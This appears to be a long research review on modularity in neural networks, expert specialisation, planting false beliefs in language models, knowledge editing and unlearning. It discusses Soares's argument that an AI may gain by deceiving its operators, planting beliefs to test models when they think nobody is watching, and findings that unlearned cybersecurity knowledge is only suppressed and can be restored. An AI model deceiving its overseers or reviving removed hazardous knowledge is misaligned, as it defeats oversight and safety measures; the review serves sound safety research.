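The modularity score is the proportion of connections that fall inside modules, minus the proportion expected by chance. Clune and colleagues searched for accurate networks at every combination of connection penalty and modularity, and found perfect ones at almost all of them. Selecting for accuracy alone therefore did not push evolution away from non-modular designs, but the perfect networks with the lowest penalties were all highly modular. The result held when the penalty depended only on the number of connections and when the inputs were placed at random. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga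 and colleagues, 2015) found that a connection penalty also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy.

In these experiments, separation improved accuracy and adaptability as well as saving connections, which contradicts the argument's conclusion. However, the task had two separate parts. Clune and colleagues also used a task that doesn't divide, deciding whether any four of the eight pixels were black. The connection cost raised the modularity score on that task too, but by less. A network can evidently have modular wiring even when its task has no separate parts. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that modules took on different functions only when the features of the environment were separable, and mostly when resources were tight.

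The penalty on connections can also be too high. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) studied networks trained by reinforcement learning to move towards a goal. It reports that separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement emerged as the penalty increased, but that performance collapsed beyond a certain point.

### Experts that share subjects

Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design to reduce the computation for each token. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's activation vector by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then runs only the experts with the highest weights and adds up their outputs in proportion to their weights.

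With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the layer uses two experts per token, it computes 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's and skips the other two. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that such models can run as little as 2 to 15% of their parameters on each token. The design doesn't save neurons, because the model still stores every expert.

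If one expert handled chemical weapons and nothing else, a developer could delete it. Researchers disagree about how close real experts come to such specialisation. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) finds that much the same group of experts handles most of the processing in every subject. In three models, the groups for different subjects had an average overlap of about 0.87, where 1 means identical. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that the router has to send similar activation vectors to similar experts, so experts can specialise by subject only as far as the activations differ by subject. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in the first layer whether it appeared in everyday text or in code, but the router's choices diverged in later layers.

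In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found specialisation on a finer scale than subjects. They used a language model to label hundreds of experts and concluded that the experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues, however, think that each expert handles several unrelated things. For each expert in gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted them by meaning, using about 50 groups in total. An expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with one for an expert with a single narrow topic and about 16.6 for a random assignment. One is too strict a standard, because a broad subject such as medicine could span several groups, but 11.3 is still closer to the random figure.

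Lasy and colleagues suggest that, as in the toy model, unrelated subjects interfere less when they share an expert because they seldom occur together.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, reconcile much of this by looking at the neurons inside the experts. In six models, they measured how much each neuron contributed to the output on texts about mathematics, medicine, code and other subjects, and picked the top 6.25% for each subject. Two samples of text from the same subject shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different subjects shared 15 to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Experts usually contained neurons for several subjects, but the router more often selected those with an unusually large share of neurons for the subject at hand.

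A developer who wanted to remove a subject from such a model would therefore do better to target neurons across many experts than to delete whole experts. This would still be imprecise, because at least a quarter of the top neurons changed when the sample changed, and some served other subjects. The top neurons also varied with the form of the text. Multiple-choice questions and free-form text in the same category shared only about 35% of their top neurons, averaged over several cut-offs.

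Part of the mixing comes from how engineers train these models. Without intervention, routers tend to overuse a few experts, so training usually includes a penalty for uneven use. If the penalty applies to every batch of text and a batch contains only a few documents, the router has to spread even a single subject over all the experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes clearer specialisation in a model that did not have to balance its experts within each sequence. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) reports that balancing over a much larger batch made experts more specialised by subject and improved the model's performance. Training was 5.8% slower, or 2.6% slower after a small adjustment.

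What experts specialize in also depends on how much text is routed at once. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which routing each token separately produced experts that specialized in superficial grammatical features, while routing whole sequences produced experts that specialized in subject areas. *EMO* (2026) compromises by selecting each token's experts from a pool shared by the whole document.

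Routing may also make individual neurons correspond more closely to single concepts. Herbst and colleagues tested how well a single neuron could identify each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX. Neurons in experts did better than neurons in ordinary models, and the advantage was greatest in models that used the smallest fraction of their experts at a time. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because it used the best neuron in the best expert, which gives a model with many experts more chances to succeed. It also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it.

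### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code while limiting the number of connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string.

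For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and other components that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same error on its training text. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has positive activity for a double mark and negative activity for a single one. An attention head, a part of the model that copies information from earlier tokens, then passes the type of mark to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections in total, including the nine, which limits how many other functions can depend on them.

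More complicated tasks gave less tidy results. The main components for counting nested brackets had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some concepts were still spread over neurons that were also used for other things. Deleting a circuit badly impaired performance on its own task, but this test doesn't measure performance on the other tasks, so it provides only half the evidence needed for a double dissociation.

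At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but increased its error. When Gao and colleagues widened a model and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, its error fell and its circuits got smaller. The wider model has more places to put each connection, and each neuron has fewer connections on average. When connections were limited, extra neurons therefore let the model separate its functions with less error.

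The trend has not yet carried over to large models. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge. At small scale, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one by one, far more than in dense models.

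Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Some of the extra computation is due to imperfect training methods, which leave many neurons permanently inactive, but much of it is due to hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Weights scattered among zeros don't form solid blocks, so it is usually faster to use the block units and multiply the zeros too.

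## Whether one belief can be kept apart from the rest

Sparse connections can keep two functions apart, but beliefs stored in different parts of a network may still affect each other when the network reasons. Suppose one group of neurons stores the belief that a shop opens at nine, and another stores the belief that it is now eight. Switching off either group leaves the other belief intact, so the two would pass a test of double dissociation. A network that uses both beliefs will still conclude that the shop is closed.

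To be kept apart from the rest, a belief must be encapsulated, meaning that nothing else in the mind can draw on it or revise it. Fodor attributed encapsulation to perception and denied it to belief. Separate storage doesn't guarantee encapsulation, and two beliefs that share neurons may still never interact because no task requires both. A developer who hides a fact needs it to stay hidden while the model reasons from everything else it knows. A developer who plants a false belief, perhaps to see how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, needs the model to keep that belief when reasoning with true ones.

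### Beliefs as a web

The classic argument against keeping one belief apart from the rest comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured everything a person believes as one fabric that touches experience only along its edges (*Two dogmas of empiricism*, 1951). When an observation conflicts with a person's beliefs, some belief has to change, and so do others logically connected to it. But the observation doesn't determine which belief has to change. A person can keep any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, for example by dismissing the observation as a hallucination.

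In Quine's picture, a person can protect a false belief, but the more that is connected to it, the more they have to change elsewhere. Someone who stops believing that there are brick houses on Elm Street has to change few other beliefs, while someone who gives up a law of physics has to change many. If language models resemble this picture, it should be easy to give one a false belief about Elm Street and hard to give it a false law of physics.

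Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied a similar idea to lies in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008). Facts leave traces in other facts, and a liar rarely thinks of every trace. A man who invents a business trip, for example, soon has to invent a secret client, and then a reason why nobody can phone his boss. Yudkowsky stresses that some connections are far stronger than others, and he doesn't claim that every lie comes out. A penny on Earth pulls on the Moon, but nobody could work out from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails.

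Yudkowsky suggested that a single pebble implies the laws of physics, but his readers thought this overstated the connections between truths. One commenter replied that electromagnetic and nuclear forces hold a pebble together, so much the same pebble could exist under a different law of gravity. Someone who wants to hide a particular fact therefore can't tell how easily others could infer it just from the general claim that truths are connected.

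### Soares's argument

Nate Soares turned the idea into an argument about AI in MIRI's *Truth and Advantage* (2023). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of advanced AI. An AI could sometimes achieve its aims better by deceiving its operators, and Soares sees three ways to stop it. They could make deception useless to it, keep it from noticing that deception is useful, or keep it from acting on what it notices. He thinks the first is as hard as the whole problem of giving an AI the right goals. He illustrates the other two with an AI that must not discover that the Earth is round. The argument has five premises:

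(1) A capable AI discovers truths by combining general tools with scattered facts.

(2) Truths are so interconnected that many combinations lead to the same one.

(3) The AI needs these tools and facts for its work, so removing them would ruin its abilities.

(4) The AI need not hold a weak version of the unwanted belief first, so training can't catch the belief while it is forming.

Therefore, blocking one route to a truth only delays its discovery.

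An AI works out how to use a fact in much the same way that it works out the fact itself, so training it not to use the fact will also fail when it approaches the subject in a new way.

Soares's example for the first two premises is Eratosthenes, who measured the Earth with shadows. At noon on midsummer's day, the sun stood overhead in Syene. In Alexandria, about 800 km to the north, it was about 7.2 degrees away from overhead. That is a fiftieth of a circle, so the Earth's circumference must be about 50 × 800 = 40,000 km. An AI committed to a flat Earth could explain both shadows by placing the sun nearby, at a height of 800 ÷ tan 7.2°, or about 6,300 km. This is the kind of adjustment Quine described. But in a third city, 5,000 km from Syene, the angle should be 45 degrees on a round Earth and only about 38 degrees under the nearby sun, so the AI would need another false belief to explain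 the difference.

The example also explains the fourth premise. Before the discovery, the AI was learning trigonometry, how shadows work, and where the two cities are. None of these is a weak version of the belief that the Earth is round, but together they can produce that belief suddenly. Soares grants that people might notice the new belief when it appears, but argues that nothing they do in training beforehand will reliably prevent it.

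For the fifth premise, Soares mentions Paul Tibbets, the pilot who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Tibbets's mother probably taught him not to hurt people, but the lesson didn't apply to the situation as he later saw it. Soares admits that he offers little defence of the parallel between finding truths and using them, so this premise has the least support.

Readers of the post mostly disputed the third premise. One proposed having another model rewrite all the training data to fit a flat Earth. Another replied that this could work in principle but would make the AI less capable, a loss they thought worth accepting. A third warned that an AI certain of a falsehood might come to distrust all evidence against it and end up with a very strange picture of the world. Another objection was that an AI made to believe only the sentence "the Earth is not round" might take this literally and conclude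 that the Earth is some sort of curved polygon, which would have all the consequences its makers wanted to avoid.

One reader found it hard to imagine a general AI that failed to notice the Earth's shape, and preferred to build only narrow ones. This fits the scope of Soares's concern. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, a summary of their later exchange, Holden Karnofsky writes that Soares was worried about training AI to do scientific research that makes a real difference. Such an AI needs most of the tools that lead to unwelcome truths, unlike a program that only sorts mail.

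Whether one belief can be kept apart from the rest depends largely on whether the rest imply it. The Earth's shape affects shadows, horizons, time zones and flight times, so it can be worked out from them. The combination of a safe affects almost nothing, so it can't be recovered by reasoning once it's removed. The fact that deception can benefit the deceiver is more like the Earth's shape, because it follows from general facts about people, such as that they can't check everything. Knowledge of chemical weapons probably lies in between, since general chemistry implies some of it and the rest came from experiments.

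### Minds that don't join things up

People often fail to make such connections in everyday life. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis described his own confusion about Princeton, where he taught philosophy. He had believed that a certain street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different beliefs on different occasions, so he didn't notice the contradiction.

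Standard formal models of belief can't represent such a person. *Fragmentation and the preface paradox* describes a "Unified Picture" of belief that underlies much of decision theory and formal logic. One version represents a person's beliefs by the set of possible worlds that the person hasn't ruled out. If A and B are true in every world in the set, so is everything that follows from them, which makes encapsulation impossible by definition. No possible world fits Lewis's three beliefs, so his set is empty. The model then implies that he believed everything, because any statement is true in all the members of an empty set.

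In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) present the two views as rival theories of how minds store beliefs. They name the first after Quine's web of belief, but note that scholars disagree about whether he meant to describe actual minds.

| Question | Web | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the mind store beliefs? | In one database | In fragments that it can access separately |
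| What adjusts when a belief changes? | Every belief that would conflict with it | Normally only beliefs in the same fragment |
| Can a belief have several copies? | No | Yes |
| Which beliefs resist change most? | Those that would force the most other changes | Those with the most copies |

Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw some of their evidence from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In a second room, the bell rings without food until the dog stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. This happens in people too, and researchers have seen it after as many as 160 trials without the reward. They infer that the second room changed one copy of the association and left another untouched. They give the same explanation for why training that reduces a person's implicit bias tends to wear off. Language models that can recall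 a fact in only one language look like another case of separate copies.

A simpler explanation is that the dog may have learned one consistent rule, that the bell means food except in the second room. A single database could store that rule without duplicates. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also see no important difference between a mind with two databases and one that can only reach half of its single database at a time, and they leave open what evidence could distinguish bad organisation from bad search. Behaviour alone may never settle this for people, but researchers can switch off parts of a network to find out whether a second copy exists.

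Fragmentation could even be useful. Lengbeyer (2025), in *Can compartmentalization make sense of an agent holding inconsistent beliefs?*, argues that people store beliefs in clusters, each tied to a kind of task. This saves them from searching their whole memory, and it lets them use a simplified idea where it works without reconciling it with a more accurate one. The philosopher Simon Evnine holds that people need a single system of beliefs because anything they know might be relevant. Lengbeyer replies that a belief can be relevant to a topic without being relevant to the task at hand.

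The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti objects that some people notice that their beliefs conflict and still don't correct them. Lengbeyer suggests that they may be switching rapidly between tasks without noticing. That reply makes his theory hard to test, because it could explain away almost any case of two conflicting beliefs being used together. A theory also predicts very little if it can add a fragment for each new inconsistency. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, is sympathetic to fragmentation but counts building such models among its unsolved problems.

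### Heavy boots

Some internet forum users argue that compartments need no explanation, because failing to connect two beliefs is normal and connecting them takes work. Their favourite example is an informal survey in which two students phoned 30 people and asked what happens to a pen that an astronaut lets go of on the Moon. Just under half knew that it would fall. The students asked the others why the Apollo astronauts hadn't floated away. About a fifth of those people changed their answer, and about half replied that the astronauts wore heavy boots.

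It's easy to believe that people simply hadn't thought of the astronauts, and weren't hiding them from themselves. A person with 10,000 beliefs has about 50 million pairs to compare, and would have to check about 167 billion groups of three to be sure of catching an error like Lewis's. Checking a whole set of beliefs for consistency is harder still. Even in the simplest kind of logic, the time taken by every known method can grow exponentially with the number of statements.

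However, people who mention heavy boots have connected the belief about the pen with the belief about the astronauts, and they kept both by adding a third, as Quine said people could. Many of them also seem not to have known that gravity pulls on light things as well as heavy ones, and without knowing that, they couldn't infer anything about the pen from the astronauts. The survey therefore supports fragmentation before the second question and something closer to the web after it. It also illustrates that considering two beliefs together doesn't guarantee that people will drop the false one.

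### Edited facts and their consequences

Researchers can test this directly in language models by changing one belief and looking for changes in others. Early methods edited the weights. They treated a weight matrix as a kind of lookup table and calculated a change that linked the representation of a subject, such as a footballer, to a new answer, such as a different club. Related facts, such as the league he plays in, should then change too, while his nationality should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) calls the wanted changes positive ripple effects and the unwanted ones negative ripple effects.

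Cohen and colleagues built the first large test of this, RippleEdits, with about 5,000 edits. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that edit weights got fewer than half of the ripple effects right, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Later methods have improved much more on some parts of the test than on others. *SUIT* (2025) compares its method with the recent AlphaEdit and the older MEMIT on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects.

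| What should happen after the edit | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new fact holds under another name for the subject | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Facts that follow logically from it change too | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Answers that combine it with one further fact change too | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| Other facts about the subject stay the same | 60% | 50% | 22% |

After an edit with AlphaEdit, the model always recognised the new fact under another name but updated only about a fifth of the fact's logical consequences. It also got wrong 40% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The new belief was therefore neither kept separate from the model's other beliefs nor integrated with them.

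The exact figures deserve some caution. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the test includes only edits that took hold, so different methods may be scored on different facts. In its own experiments, a fair comparison of logical consequences could use only eight or nine edits per model.

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) measured how much the representations of 11,427 facts overlap. This overlap predicted which other facts an edit would disturb, with a rank correlation on average 62% higher than that of an existing measure, GradSim. An edit can therefore disturb logically unrelated facts if the model represents them similarly. Because this unwanted spread comes from how the model stores facts, better separation of the representations might prevent it, but would not make the model update the facts that logically follow from the edit.

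### Planting a belief with documents

A newer method plants a belief by training the model on many invented documents written as if it were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models come to believe facts planted this way. For each fact, a language model wrote a description of a world in which the fact is true, including background and implications. It then produced 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this training with AlphaEdit and the most convincing system prompt they could find.

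They measured the depth of a belief in three ways. First, they checked whether the model used the fact in indirectly related tasks. For example, a model trained to believe that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F, had to program a smart oven or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Second, they challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false and asking it to reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the belief for four turns. Third, they examined the model's internal representations with linear probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones.

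Trained models usually passed all three tests. They applied the fact in contexts several steps removed from those in which they had learned it, defended it in debate, and represented it much as they represented true statements. Prompted models also used the fact in tasks, but many abandoned it under pressure. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three tests, often instilling one consequence of a fact but not the others.

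Success in training a model to believe a false fact depended heavily on how plausible the fact was. Slocum and colleagues used 24 false facts in four groups, ranging from recent events that the model couldn't have known about to "egregious" claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The egregious beliefs were fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. This looks like a fragmented belief, which the model applied in one task and rejected in another.

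A stricter probe found the same divide. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and searched for a single direction that would separate false statements from true ones, testing it each time on a subject it hadn't trained on. It identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about somewhat earlier events. The difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected those words instead.

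These results fit Quine's picture quite well. Facts about a golfer's career, like his Elm Street example, are tied to few other beliefs, while the law of gravity is tied to many. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Egregious facts also needed more varied documents. When the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, belief in one such fact fell from 80% to 50%, while belief in more plausible facts didn't fall.

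But a further comparison suggests that the belief spreads mainly because the training documents already present it in many contexts, rather than because the model infers its consequences. The researchers replaced the varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of the original description. The models answered direct questions about the fact almost as well as before, but they applied it much less in related tasks. If models automatically inferred the consequences of what they believe, the paraphrases should have worked nearly as well as the varied documents.

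### Belief or pretence

A model might act as if a fact were true without believing it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that planted beliefs may be role-play or depend on context, and that checking for them is no easier than checking what an ordinary model believes. Slocum and colleagues tested for role-play by telling a model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas most of the trained models passed that test. Simple pretence therefore can't explain their result.

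More recently, researchers have deliberately made a model's beliefs depend on context. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a tag stating its fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag and counted how often the model acted on it without citing the prompt in its answer or its reasoning. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

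To look for hidden disbelief, the researchers translated the model's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms were common when the original model processed the trained model's answers that treated a false fact from the tag as true. In the trained model, they were about as rare as when it processed true facts. The trained model abandoned its beliefs more easily when questioned than models trained on a single fact did. The researchers then rewarded it for not citing the tag, which raised its scores further. They acknowledge that this makes the scores harder to trust, because a model can learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more deeply.

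The method gives the model something like Lengbeyer's clusters, with a belief that applies in one context and not in others. It could let a developer switch a belief on for a test and off afterwards. But the tag only confines the belief to a conversation. The belief is still supposed to affect everything within that conversation, so it isn't encapsulated.

### Beliefs that leak

Training a model to hold one belief can also change others that have no logical connection with it, much as narrow training changes unrelated behaviour in emergent misalignment. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call one such effect reality drift. They trained models on documents that gave them hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. The documents mentioned invented companies and products, which the models came to treat as real, as intended. But the models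 also began to treat things the documents never mentioned as real. In Qwen3-14B, the average probability assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%.

Logical connections between beliefs wouldn't produce this, since the existence of one invented company is no reason to believe that Harry Potter is real. Perhaps the easiest way for the model to lower its error on such documents is to become more likely to call anything real. This would be another case where training reaches a broad solution more easily than a narrow one.

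Nutter and colleagues reduced the drift by training the raw language model, before it was made into a chatbot, and then adding the resulting change in weights to the finished chatbot. They also tried this on five false facts. The chatbot believed them slightly less strongly than after ordinary training, with a score of 82 against 93, but 73% of the drift on made-up things disappeared. Most of the drift was therefore a side effect of the training method rather than a result of having the belief.

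### What happens when a model reasons for longer

Both sides can accept nearly all of these results, because most of the tests involve short answers. They disagree about what more thinking will do. A rough calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a hidden truth can be reached by *k* independent routes, and each step of reasoning has a probability *p* of completing any given route. The chance that the truth is still hidden after *t* steps is

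(1 − *p*)^(*kt*)

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance (*p*) of finding a given route to a truth at each step. Over 100 steps, a truth with one route stays hidden 90% of the time. With 50 routes, it stays hidden less than 1% of the time, and blocking half of them raises that figure only to 8%. In effect, Soares argues that the number of routes (*k*) is large for the truths that matter and that *p* rises with the model's ability. On the fragmentation view, *p* stays close to zero when the pieces of information belong to different contexts, and extra steps in the wrong context don't help.

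To test whether more reasoning weakens planted beliefs, Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and told it to think critically about possible contradictions. They lengthened its reasoning in four ways, for example by asking for up to 30 steps or by forcing it to use a fixed number of tokens. None of these consistently weakened the beliefs. The model switched between the false claim and the true one while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases, usually towards the truth when the planted fact was egregious and towards the falsehood when it was plausible. In one case it recalled that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes but still settled on the planted figure of 450°F.

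Among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models held the planted false beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones. This counts against the idea that a more capable model will recognize on its own that a planted belief is false.

This result is weaker evidence against Soares. The longest useful reasoning was about 1,200 tokens (roughly 900 words), after which the model repeated itself. The researchers also suspect that current training gives models little reason to question their own beliefs, and that future training might give them more. Most importantly, the model could consult only its memory, which the false documents had already altered. The AI in Soares's example, by contrast, keeps encountering new shadows, and each one requires another adjustment that is consistent with the others.

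A better experiment would plant falsehoods that the model finds equally plausible but that differ in how many independent observations contradict them. The model would then work on long tasks that require it to take measurements and use the results. If Soares is right, it should first give up the falsehoods that the most observations contradict, and it should be more likely to give them up the longer it works. If fragmentation is the better account, the number of contradicting observations should matter little until a task makes the model use the belief and the evidence together. Researchers would also have to record how often the model notices a conflict and explains it away, because final answers alone would not distinguish this from failing to notice the conflict.

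Deleting a fact from a model may have different effects than replacing it with a falsehood. A falsehood about nerve agents can contradict other chemistry the model has learned. Deleting the fact creates no contradiction that could reveal the gap. But it also leaves no wrong answer in the fact's place, so the model may work out the fact again from its remaining knowledge when a task requires it.

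## Removing one body of knowledge after training

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Much of the early interest came from privacy and copyright law, and developers now also want to remove knowledge about weapons and hacking. Unlearning is the most direct test of step 3 in the argument from compression, because if a network stores a body of knowledge separately, removing it should not harm anything else. Most attempts have failed, though not necessarily because concepts overlap.

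### What counts as removal

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as making a model trained on data *D* behave like a model trained on everything in *D* except a part *F*. Unlearning therefore has to remove what the model learned from *F* and leave the rest of its knowledge intact.

Researchers call the comparison model an oracle. It will still give the right answer some probability, by guessing or by working it out from other knowledge, so "gone" doesn't mean a probability of zero. Skow and colleagues measure what is left as

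residual access = (*p*_U − *p*_O) / (*p*_F − *p*_O)

where *p* is the average probability of the correct answer in the unlearned model (U), the oracle (O) and the original model with its full knowledge (F). If these are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, a quarter of the access remains. A negative result is also a failure. A model that finds the right answer less likely than an ignorant model would is avoiding it, and someone could notice the avoidance.

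Retraining without the target text produces a model that never learned from it, but in Axios' *Machine forgetting* (2024) the computer scientist Seth Neel calls this basically a "non-starter" because of the computing it requires. Most methods edit the finished model instead. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step so that the error on the target text rises, and GradDiff combines this with ordinary training on text the model should retain. NPO and SimNPO also train on the model's outputs. RMU works inside the network, shifting the activations for target text away from their usual values while holding those for other text in place.

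*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced the unlearning method RMU and a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions leave out sensitive details and serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. RMU lowered the score on this test and preserved general ability in areas such as biology and computer science, so it seemed to remove the hazardous knowledge while keeping the rest.

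A model can fail a multiple-choice quiz and still have the knowledge being tested. To answer a question, it only has to rank one letter above three others at a single position in the text. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that disrupting this ranking is enough to ruin the score, even if the model's activations still contain everything needed to write out the answer.

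They also prove, more generally, that a method can stop a language model's output from revealing anything about an answer without changing how much the model's internal vector contains about it. In its last step, the model multiplies this vector by a matrix *W* to give every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. With two tokens, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. If some direction in the internal space raises all scores equally, the model can store the answer along it without affecting the output. The earlier layers determine how much the vector contains, and *W* determines how much of that the output reveals.

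Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for such hidden knowledge by training small decoders to write answers directly from the activations at each layer, then testing them on questions left out of the decoders' training. For a question about a news story whose answer was 2005, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder three layers before the end produced 2005. The decoders also recovered a lot of the knowledge that simpler linear probes had suggested RMU removed.

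### Twenty-three models that seemed to forget

Shone and Dunlap, whose work on single neurons supported Cammarata's view, later examined how unlearning methods lower the score. They tested 23 publicly available unlearned models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions from the same benchmark. According to the news site Infobae, accuracy had fallen towards chance while general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then ignored the answer letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

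A model can rank the correct answer first on most questions even after losing almost two thirds of its knowledge. If it keeps a share *k* of its knowledge and guesses among four answers on the rest, it will rank the correct one first on *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 of the questions, which is more than half once *k* exceeds a third. Some of the 14 models may therefore have lost almost that much, and the other nine may have kept up to a third. The wording of an answer can also give it away to a model that wasn't trained on the subject, which a comparison with an oracle would reveal. The study didn't test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

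The evidence from inside the models is harder to dismiss. In the models with the lowest quiz scores, some neurons had become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but remained weakly active on other text. Their output adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, with the subject itself as the trigger. The models do well on general tests because they work much as before when the trigger is absent.

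By contrast, models treated with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or a method called TAR seem to work out the answer in the middle layers and then suppress it near the end. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that these methods made some neurons 3 to 50 times more active, and TAR made them hundreds of times more active. These neurons had already been active on all kinds of text, so the damage spread beyond cybersecurity.

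In some of the models, reversing a small part of the change inside the network made many of the lost answers rank first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The suppression therefore depended on specific neurons and had not erased those answers.

Earlier work had reached a similar conclusion by testing models' behavior. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on others. They chose facts that couldn't be inferred from one another, so the retraining couldn't have taught the models the test answers. According to 凤凰网, accuracy still returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge remained than fast relearning alone, which might only mean that the material is easy to learn.

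### A network whose features are known

Nobody knows exactly where a language model stores a fact, so it is hard to tell whether an edit removed it. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) avoids this problem by using a small network much like the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The network compresses 16 features into four dimensions and reconstructs them with a ReLU. Each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others. The researchers placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions along one line, then tried to make the network stop reconstructing B while still reconstructing A.

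Their first result concerns linear edits. If the directions of A and B have a cosine of ρ, any linear map that deletes B and leaves A unchanged must stretch some activations by a factor of at least

1/√(1 − ρ²)

At a cosine of 0.6 this is only 1.25, but at 0.99 it is about 7, so the edit also magnifies noise. At 1 or −1 no such map exists. This is an exact version of step 3 for packed features, in which overlap makes a clean linear removal noisier but rules it out only when the directions lie on the same line.

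B is easier to silence when the output is non-linear. The table gives averages over 30 networks. The detection score is the chance that a random input with B gets a higher B output than a random input without B, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Change to the network | Detection of B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.020 |
| Delete B's direction from the layer | 0.50 | 0.046 |
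| Train B's output to stay low | 0.50 | 0.020 |

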